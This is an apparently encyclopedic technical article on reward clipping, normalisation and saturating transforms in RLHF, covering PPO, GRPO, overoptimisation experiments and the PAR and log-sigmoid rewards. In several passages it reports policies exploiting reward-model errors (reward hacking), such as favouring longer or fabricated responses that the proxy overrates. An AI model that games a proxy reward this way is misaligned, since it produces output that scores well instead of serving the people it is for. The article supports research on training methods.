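# Reward clipping and related heuristics in reward-guided fine-tuning

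## How a model is fine-tuned against a learned reward, and how the reward goes wrong

Reward-guided fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. A model that already writes fluent text, called the policy, produces responses to prompts. A second model, the reward model, scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model is fitted to human judgments, this process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The version it starts from is the reference policy, usually a model that has already learned from example responses. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that people want. The reward error is the difference between the proxy reward and the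 true reward for a given response.

Reward error tends to grow as training proceeds, and extreme scores can destabilise training, so practitioners often alter the score before passing it to the optimiser. They cut it off at fixed limits (reward clipping), subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation (reward normalisation), or pass it through a curve that flattens out (a saturating reward). These fixes are common and easy to apply, but researchers disagree about whether they address the reward model's errors or only keep training stable.

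### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they asked for the best of four continuations instead. Most later work uses pairs. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x as

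p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number. Its trainers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected.

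This formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better, because the comparisons do not determine a zero point for either prompt. Implementers choose one by convention. For example, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses.

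The scores also have no upper limit. The linear layer can output any real number, and when every labeller agrees on a pair, the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap between the two scores widens. Disagreement among labellers restrains the gap, since a model that predicts 99% where people split 70 to 30 incurs a large loss. But this restraint is weak when the gap is already large. Widening a gap from 5 to 10 moves the predicted preference by less than one percentage point, so the comparisons carry little information about how large such a gap should be.

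The labels are noisy. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Some errors are systematic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) examined the test pairs on which its reward models differed most from human preference. In the Chinese data, the model gave higher scores to noticeably longer responses that contained fabricated facts. In the English data, it gave lower scores to responses that admitted a lack of information.

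### The objective and its optimum

If the optimiser pursued the proxy reward alone, it would pursue these errors too. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and the coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat (the unit of divergence). According to Zheng and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing early onto a single kind of response and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

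The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The derivation is short. For a fixed prompt, collect both terms under one expectation and the objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

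So the optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted exponentially by score. A score advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A response that the reward model overrates by 1 gets the same boost as one that is actually better by 1. When rewards are normalised, subtracting a constant from all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because Z(x) absorbs it, but dividing the scores by 2 has the same effect as doubling β.

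Computing Z(x) for a language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula so that the policy can learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Methods that use a reward model approach the optimum step by step through reinforcement learning.

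### One update of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the long-standing choice for this kind of fine-tuning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero until the response ends. PPO needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come from any point in the text.

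In each update, the current policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the score counts as a reward at the last token. Every token, including the last, also receives a KL penalty term, −β·log(π(y_t)/π_ref(y_t)), where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

The critic then supplies a baseline. At each token one computes the surprise δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t, where V_t is the critic's prediction before the token, r_t the reward at that token, and γ a discount factor that is commonly 1 for text. The advantage of a token, meaning how much better it did than the baseline, is a weighted sum of the surprises from that token onward:

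A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

When λ is near 0, the advantage estimate is steady but depends on the critic being right, whereas a λ near 1 makes it rely on the rewards received, which are noisy. For example, if the critic predicts 2 at the start of a response and the reward model scores the finished response 5, the first token has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3, with γ and λ both set to 1 and ignoring the KL penalty.

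Next comes the policy step. Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ_t·A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_t).

Ratio clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing any token's probability. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the token's probability increases the objective only until the probability is 20% above its old value. With a negative advantage, the gain from lowering it stops at 20% below. Within these limits, a large advantage still has a stronger effect on the update than a small one.

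Last, the critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Because the difference is squared, an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1.

### GRPO: a group in place of the critic

Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic now dominate practice. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in the *DeepSeekMath* paper. A critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out, so dropping it saves a great deal of memory. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and sets the advantage of response i to

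A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

All tokens in a response share that advantage. The clipped ratio is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is usually part of the loss rather than the reward.

Normalisation is thus part of the algorithm here, and it also keeps any advantage in a group of G responses from exceeding √(G−1). If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 10, the top one gets an advantage of about 1.7, and it would still get about 1.7 if its score were 100. But the higher score would shrink the differences between the other three. Their advantages would change from −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28 to −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55, so the update would hardly distinguish between them.

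If every response in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, only the KL term still produces a gradient. If the rewards differ slightly, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason, although this gives less weight to hard questions that only a few of the responses get right. With a learned reward model, a small difference in score may also be only reward error.

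### Two ways of leaving the training data behind

The reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses faces a large shift in its inputs when it scores a very different policy. They collected new labels for the current policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with only the original data. For simple stylistic tasks, the extra labels made no difference, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

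This movement is systematic because the optimiser favours responses with high proxy reward, including those the reward model overrates. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO without special precautions, the rewards gradually moved away from their original distribution and developed a long tail. The responses got longer and more uniform, and neither human raters nor GPT-4 judged them better.

The prompts also change, because users of a deployed model ask things that are not in the preference data. This would happen even if fine-tuning left the policy unchanged. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure both shifts with one number, the coverage coefficient. It is the root mean square, over the reward model's training data, of the ratio between how often a prompt and response occur together in deployment and how often they occur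 together in that data. It equals 1 when the two distributions match. It is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor, and the KL penalty affects only the policy factor. The later discussion of shift covers what the coefficient implies for the size of the reward error.

### Overoptimisation measured

Most later work starts from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used models of the GPT-3 series, so its numbers are of historical interest, but its design is still standard. Human labels are too expensive to measure true quality at every stage of training, so the experiment replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.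 They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they went. The two optimisation methods were PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward went on rising. That later stage is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted coefficients, the gold score followed

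best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The PPO curve declines more gradually and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction for n = 60,000 was then confirmed. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and came at a greater distance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more, though only two policy sizes were tested.

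Ordinary noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy reward would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise is of some other kind or the relation between the proxy and gold rewards no longer holds outside the training data. They thought the second was mainly responsible. Their example is a reward model that learns "longer is better" from data in which this is true, and keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

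They found that with a KL penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence, so the gold score levelled off earlier. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The proxy reward was higher with the penalty, however, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and acknowledged that a gold model cannot reveal errors that human labellers make.

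*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, so training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a result on the KL penalty that is compatible with the older one, although the two appear to conflict. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and used another language model as judge. With the raw proxy reward, the final policy won 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons against the model it had started from. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. But they compared runs after equal amounts of training, not at equal divergence, so a penalty that acts like early stopping would produce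 the same pattern.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the rule fit closely (R² = 0.992), and growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse. A plain log M fit almost as well (0.990), and slightly better once the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

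The theory behind the rule limits how much a policy can gain, but its proofs assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. Optimising such a proxy never lowers expected quality, so the theory does not account for the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, which comes from worse proxies. The experiments behind the rule also used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not reinforcement learning of the policy itself.

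### Four things called clipping

"Clipping" in this literature can mean limiting the reward, the probability ratio, the log-ratio used to estimate the KL penalty, or the gradient norm, and a single training run often uses several of these. A few sampled responses with extreme ratios can make the KL estimate very noisy, so implementers may confine the log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ. Tang and colleagues show that this reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more sampling cannot remove. Gradient-norm clipping is a general precaution in training neural networks, and Zheng and colleagues count it among the less critical tricks for PPO.

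| Operation | What has a limit | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Proxy reward of a response | Replace a score outside a fixed range by the nearest end of the range | All responses beyond the limit earn the same reward, so the objective changes |
| Ratio clipping | New probability of a token divided by its old probability | Remove any further gain outside 1−ε to 1+ε | Limits one policy update; the reward stays as it was |
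| Log-ratio clipping | Log of policy probability over reference probability, for a sampled response | Confine the value to −τ to τ | Steadies the KL estimate; undercharges responses far more likely than under the reference policy |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Length of the gradient vector | Scale the vector down to a maximum length | Shortens the step and keeps its direction |

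## The case for clipping as protection against unstable updates

The oldest argument for reward clipping is that it limits the size of the optimiser's steps. A response changes the policy in proportion to how far its reward lies from the baseline, so one extreme score can outweigh the rest of a batch, whether or not that score is accurate. The practice of bounding rewards for this reason comes from work on video games, where the scale of rewards varies enormously from one game to the next.

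### How one score can upset an update

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the reward model scores them 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 9.1. A basic policy-gradient update sums each response's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability over the batch. With the batch mean of 2.0 as the baseline, the last response has an advantage of 7.1, and the other seven have advantages between −1.2 and −0.8. The last response has as much weight as the other seven combined. The update also pushes down the probabilities of all seven, including the best of them, which scored 1.2. PPO's ratio clipping limits how far this step can go, but one response still largely determines its direction.

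The outlier also distorts the critic. If the critic predicts 1.0 for every response, the outlier adds 8.1², or about 66, to its squared-error loss, while the other seven together add 0.11. Training then raises the critic's predictions for similar text. If the prediction rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the next response that scores 1.2 gets an advantage of −0.8 instead of +0.2, and the update makes that response less likely. GRPO has no critic, so this part of the argument does not apply to it.

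A bad update is also harder to undo in reward-guided fine-tuning than in supervised learning, because the policy generates its own training data instead of learning from a fixed dataset. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes this danger for game-playing agents. If the agent currently favours moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and the resulting feedback loop can trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge.

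The risk of an unstable update is greatest when a reward is much larger than any before it. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) divide the critic's errors by a running estimate of their typical size. They warn that the estimate must include a new, much larger reward before the learner updates on it, or the update could be enormous. This is easy to guarantee in a simple program, but they found it needs care when many machines collect experience in parallel.

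Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, offers some protection. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. With the standard settings, a single spike, however large, moves a parameter by at most about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. But the spike stays in the running average for hundreds of steps and shrinks the ordinary updates that follow. Adam also doesn't change the relative weights within a batch, so the 9.1 still outweighs each of the others.

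### Atari and the fixed range

Mnih and colleagues trained the first deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes the screen as input and predicts the future score for each possible action. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and a target, which is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next screen. The gradient is proportional to that difference, so a reward of 1,000 can produce a gradient a thousand times as large as a reward of 1 does.

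"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" used the same network architecture and settings to learn seven Atari games. During training, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged, in order to limit the scale of the error derivatives and make it easier to use a single learning rate across games. It tested the agents on the unmodified games and acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. It clipped rewards even though it already used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales gradients much as Adam does.

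The better-known 2015 version of DQN, published in *Nature*, clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Atari scores change in whole points, so the two rules have the same effect. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the same reasons for the 2015 rule, which are that it allows shared settings across games and makes numerical optimisation easier.

This rule was applied to games with very different score scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared typical gradient sizes across 57 games. Without clipping, they spanned more than six orders of magnitude for 95% of the games. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and Pop-Art, which rescales the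 critic's targets instead of clipping rewards, reduced it to less than two. Clipping therefore helped with the problem it was meant for, but much of the variation remained. The scale of the learning targets also depends on how often rewards arrive, which limiting the size of each reward doesn't change.

Researchers in this field still use the practice. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) clips Atari rewards to −1, 0 or 1 during training and reports the raw game scores.

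This evidence applies only partly to language models. DQN had to use one learning rate across many games, each with a fixed scoring rule. A fine-tuning run usually has one reward model, so its users can adjust the learning rate to suit it. But language models, like the Atari agent, are sensitive to reward scale, and a learned reward adds a difficulty because its scale is arbitrary.

### From game scores to learned rewards

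The first large experiments with learned rewards also used Atari. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adopted the standard Atari set-up, including rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, then replaced the game's reward with a model trained on human comparisons of short video clips. They rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let them keep the settings they used with the real rewards. A limit of ±1 would be twenty standard deviations from the mean in the Atari runs, so normalisation, rather than clipping, controlled the scale of the learned reward.

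They remark that they could equally have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied behaviour. The reward scale is therefore a training setting like any other. A successor paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps and kept the value of 0.05, which its researchers had chosen by trial. They reported that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the reward scale and that the 0.05 value was important for stable training.

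Ziegler and colleagues brought reward normalisation to language models in 2019. Each time they retrained the reward model, they started from a fresh final layer, which could have changed the reward's raw scale abruptly. Normalising over the starting model's responses kept the scale consistent. But this fixes the scale only for the starting model, and as the policy changes, its rewards can still drift upwards or develop extreme values.

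Later work often computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch instead. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but can change the variance of the gradient, and high variance makes training unstable. For image generators, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that people rarely use raw rewards, and it keeps a separate running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. Otherwise, high scores on an easy prompt could be mistaken for a success of the policy.

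### Normalise, then clip

The usual recipe combines the two operations. Zheng and colleagues write it as

r̃ = clip((r − mean)/sd, −δ, δ),

where δ is the largest size, in standard deviations, that a reward may have. They credit the idea to Mnih's work, although DQN clipped raw game rewards without normalising them first. In PPO-max, their recommended version of PPO, the mean and standard deviation come from a record of past rewards, and the KL penalty comes after the clip. The order matters, since δ then limits how much a response can gain from its score but does not limit what it pays for leaving the reference policy.

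They also tried clipping the advantages. A strict limit on advantages had effects similar to a limit on rewards, but its value was harder to choose, so they recommend clipping rewards instead. They had little confidence in any particular δ, because runs with a looser limit reached higher proxy rewards without necessarily producing better responses. They advise using a loose limit together with other constraints on the policy.

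Open training libraries have such steps built in. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for training large models and lists eleven techniques that it uses to keep PPO stable. One is reward normalisation, which the example command for a 70-billion-parameter model turns on with an explicit option. The library also normalises the advantages, using statistics from all the machines in the run. Reward clipping is not on the list, so someone who follows the list relies on normalisation to control extreme scores, and how well that works depends on the batch size.

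### What the recipe does to a batch

The eight scores from earlier have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 2.69. The table shows what four treatments do to them. For the last column, we assume that earlier batches had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.125.

| Raw score | Normalised within the batch | Then clipped at δ = 0.3 | Ceiling of 2.0 first, then normalised | Normalised with past statistics, clipped at δ = 3 |
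|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.447 | −0.300 | −0.88 | −1.6 |
| 0.9 (twice) | −0.410 | −0.300 | −0.60 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 (twice) | −0.372 | −0.300 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.335 | −0.300 | −0.04 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.298 | −0.298 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 9.1 | 2.643 | 0.300 | 2.50 | 3.0 |

After normalisation within the batch, all seven ordinary responses have negative rewards because the outlier has raised the mean above them. As in the earlier GRPO example, the outlier also squeezes them together, here into a band 0.15 wide. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change the outlier's share of the update.

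Clipping at 0.3, a value that Zheng and colleagues tried, reduces that share, so the outlier counts for no more than any other response. But the clip is applied after the outlier has distorted the scale. Six of the seven ordinary rewards end up identical and the seventh differs by 0.002, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is better.

Capping rewards at 2.0 before normalisation avoids most of this. The ordinary rewards spread over a band more than seven times as wide, and the response that scored 1.2 is above average again. The outlier still ends up at 2.50 because it is far from the rest, but it no longer hides the differences among them. However, someone has to choose the ceiling in the reward model's own units. Training on comparisons does not fix the reward model's zero point for each prompt, so a ceiling of 2.0 might cut off ordinary responses to one prompt and never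 affect another.

Using past statistics combines the advantages of both methods, as long as past rewards resemble current ones. The standard deviation doesn't include the outlier, so the ordinary responses keep their order and spacing. Without clipping, however, the outlier would have a reward of about 65. Schaul and colleagues warned about this case, in which a large reward arrives before the scale has adjusted to it, and a limit of 3 gives real protection here.

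### Normalisation already sets a limit

Normalisation within a batch needs no such protection against unbounded values, because the cap on GRPO's advantages holds for any batch of n normalised rewards. To see why, let d be the largest deviation from the mean. All deviations sum to zero, so the other n−1 must sum to −d. Their squares have the smallest possible total when the deviations are equal, and that total is d²/(n−1). The variance is therefore at least

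[d² + d²/(n−1)] / n = d²/(n−1),

and d divided by the standard deviation is at most √(n−1).

For eight samples the limit is 2.646, and the score of 9.1 already normalizes to 2.643. Raising that score to 910 would add only about 0.003. Some implementations, and the formula in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, divide by n−1 instead of n when computing the variance, which makes the limit (n−1)/√n, or 2.47 for eight samples.

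A clip at δ = 5 therefore has no effect on a batch of 26 or fewer responses. A clip must be tight to affect small groups, and in a batch like the one above, a tight clip mostly removes information about the ordinary responses. There is little reason to add a clip after normalisation for groups of eight or sixteen, which GRPO might use.

Clipping is more effective with large batches. Hu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 in their PPO runs, for which the limit on a normalised score is about 32. Suppose 1,023 responses have the same mean and spread as the seven ordinary ones above, and one response scores 9.1. After normalisation, the outlier becomes about 28.7, while a score of 0.8 becomes −0.69 and a score of 1.2 becomes 0.73. A clip at δ = 3 reduces the outlier by nearly a factor of ten and leaves the ordinary scores unchanged. This is the best case for the recipe, and it requires either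 a large batch or past statistics.

A second normalisation can weaken the effect of clipping. Suppose the advantages differ only because the clipped rewards differ, as they would if the critic predicted the same value for responses of equal length and there were no KL penalty. Normalising the small batch's advantages after the clip at 0.3 raises the outlier back to 2.65, slightly higher than before, and does not restore the lost differences among the other seven. In the large batch, the same step leaves the clipped outlier at about 6.7, still far below 28.7.

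### The statistical defence

A separate argument for bounding rewards comes from statistics. When a quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur more often than any exponential decay allows, the sample average is an unreliable estimate of its mean because one extreme sample can move it a long way. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, studied this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees a random reward each time. One of their remedies is the truncated mean, which replaces samples that are too large with zero before averaging.

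The simplest version assumes that the average squared reward is at most a known number u. Let p be the risk of failure one is willing to accept. The estimator counts the t-th sample only if its size is at most

B_t = √(u·t / log(1/p)).

With probability at least 1 − p, the estimate from n samples then exceeds the true mean by no more than

4·√(u·log(1/p) / n),

and the same guarantee holds in the other direction.

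The threshold grows with the sample size n to balance two errors. Discarding samples larger than B biases the estimate by at most u/B, so raising the threshold lowers this bound. Raising it also lets a single sample shift the average further, and this part of the error grows in proportion to B/n. When the threshold grows with the square root of the sample size, both errors shrink at the same rate. With u = 1 and p = 0.01, the threshold is about 4.7 at the hundredth sample and 47 at the ten-thousandth.

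The guarantee for the plain average is √(3v/(p·n)), where v is a bound on the variance. It differs from the guarantee for the truncated mean in how it depends on p, the risk of failure. If the true mean is zero and u = v = 1, then with 10,000 samples and a 5% risk of failure, the bounds are 0.069 for the truncated mean and 0.077 for the plain average, which is hardly an improvement. At a risk of one in a thousand, they are 0.11 and 0.55. Truncation therefore protects mainly against rare, large errors, which fits the practitioners' worry about a single ruinous batch. Bubeck and colleagues also use a reward that is almost always zero and very rarely huge to show that the plain average's error can be as large as its bound, up to constant factors.

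The result extends to rewards with infinite variance, as long as the average of |X|^(1+a) is finite for a reward X and some a between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks as n^(−a/(1+a)), so with a = 0.5 it takes eight times as many samples to halve the error, instead of four. In the bandit problem, a learner that uses the truncated mean earns less than one that always chooses the best option, but the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When the variance is finite, this gap is of the same order as with well-behaved rewards.

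Reward clipping in practice differs from this estimator in several ways. It sets outliers to the limit instead of to zero, which is a minor difference, and it uses a fixed threshold, which matters more because the resulting bias never goes away. For example, an option that gives a reward of 100 in one case out of a hundred and nothing otherwise has a mean reward of 1. Clipping rewards at 10 lowers the apparent mean to 0.1, so a learner will prefer an option that always gives 0.5, however many samples it collects. The estimator's threshold grows, so the rare rewards eventually count in full.

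The guarantee also requires a known bound u and independent samples from an unchanging distribution, but fine-tuning changes the policy, and with it the distribution of rewards, at every update. The truncation is centred on zero, which Bubeck and colleagues call unsatisfactory because adding the same constant to all the rewards can change which option the learner selects. A reward model's zero point is a convention, so this objection applies here unless the rewards are centred first. Their alternative, the median of means, avoids the problem by splitting the samples into blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of those averages.

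The most serious difference is that the theorem treats extreme values as noise around the mean the learner wants to know, while a reward model's extreme scores can be consistent errors. Noise averages out over enough samples, but a reward model that overrates a response gives it the same inflated score every time. If the 9.1 in the example is a mistake, sampling that response again won't correct it. Even a perfect truncated mean would only estimate the average proxy reward more reliably, with the reward error included.

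## The case for rewards that level off at high scores

A second argument for bounding rewards applies even if every update is stable. Once a response scores clearly higher than a good reference response to the same prompt, an even higher score is weak evidence of better quality, so it should earn little extra reward.

Suppose the reward model gives one response a 99% chance of beating the reference response and another a 99.9% chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their raw proxy rewards are 4.6 and 6.9 above the reference's, a difference of 2.3. Going from a 50% chance to a 91% chance also adds 2.3, though readers would notice that improvement and would hardly notice the one from 99% to 99.9%. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, conclude that these rewards are not utilities. They also doubt that a learned model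 can reliably tell a 99% response from a 99.9% one.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Their remedy follows from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if it beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The ideal policy would then write what the reference policy writes, restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·p(good | x,y).

Wang and colleagues control how strongly goodness counts by raising its probability to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a response with a 90% chance of being good gets a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and one with a 99% chance gets 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

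The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form. For any reward u, it is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(u/β). The two policies coincide when exp(u/β) = p^(1/β), which means u = log p(good | x,y). The Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability, σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference response. The reward to optimise is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This reward approaches 0 from below as the score rises, but it has no lower bound. Far below the reference, it falls almost one for one with the raw score, so improving a poor response still increases the reward by nearly as much as the raw score.

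With β = 1, optimising the raw reward multiplies the odds of the 99.9% response over the 99% response by about 10, while optimising the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Practical values of β are much smaller, which widens the contrast. At the weakest KL penalties Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness (β of about 0.09 for the raw reward and 0.02 for the transformed one), the factors at the optimum would be about 250 billion and 1.6.

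### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

u = σ(r − r_ref),

which is the reward model's own probability that the response beats the reference. The average of this reward over the policy's responses is the policy's predicted win rate. PAR therefore maximises a predicted win rate, less the KL penalty, while the log-sigmoid aims at the reference policy conditioned on good responses.

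The slope of each curve gives the extra reward for a small rise in score. This slope is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)) for PAR and 1 − σ(z) for the log-sigmoid, where z is the centred reward r − r_ref. The raw reward has a slope of 1 everywhere.

| Centred reward | PAR reward | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid reward | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | −6.002 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | −3.049 | 0.953 |
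| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | −0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The two curves have almost the same slope well above the reference, but their slopes differ by a factor of up to several hundred well below it. Under PAR, a response six points below the reference gains almost nothing from a modest improvement, because it would still lose to the reference. This matters little if the policy starts close to the reference policy and most responses initially score near the reference, but it matters more on hard prompts where the reference response is much better than anything the policy usually writes. However, the log-sigmoid has no floor, so one very low score can still dominate a batch.

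These slopes describe the reward before any further processing. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can restore most of the differences that the curve flattened. For example, if three responses have centred rewards of 4, 5 and 6, PAR turns them into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which are nearly equal. Group normalisation then turns these into −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores. When a whole group scores well above the reference, the policy's incentive to keep raising its score is therefore about as strong as it would be without PAR.

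### Why the reward needs a reference

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability, because comparisons fix only score differences. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, which is harmless if the reward is linear in the score but matters if it is curved. If ordinary responses score between 4 and 6 on one prompt and between −6 and −4 on another, an uncentred sigmoid maps the first set to 0.98 or more and the second to 0.02 or less. The sigmoid is nearly flat in both ranges, so the policy learns little from either prompt, even though the responses may differ in quality as much as they do on any other prompt.

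Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. Fu and colleagues likewise found that an uncentred sigmoid performed substantially worse than PAR.

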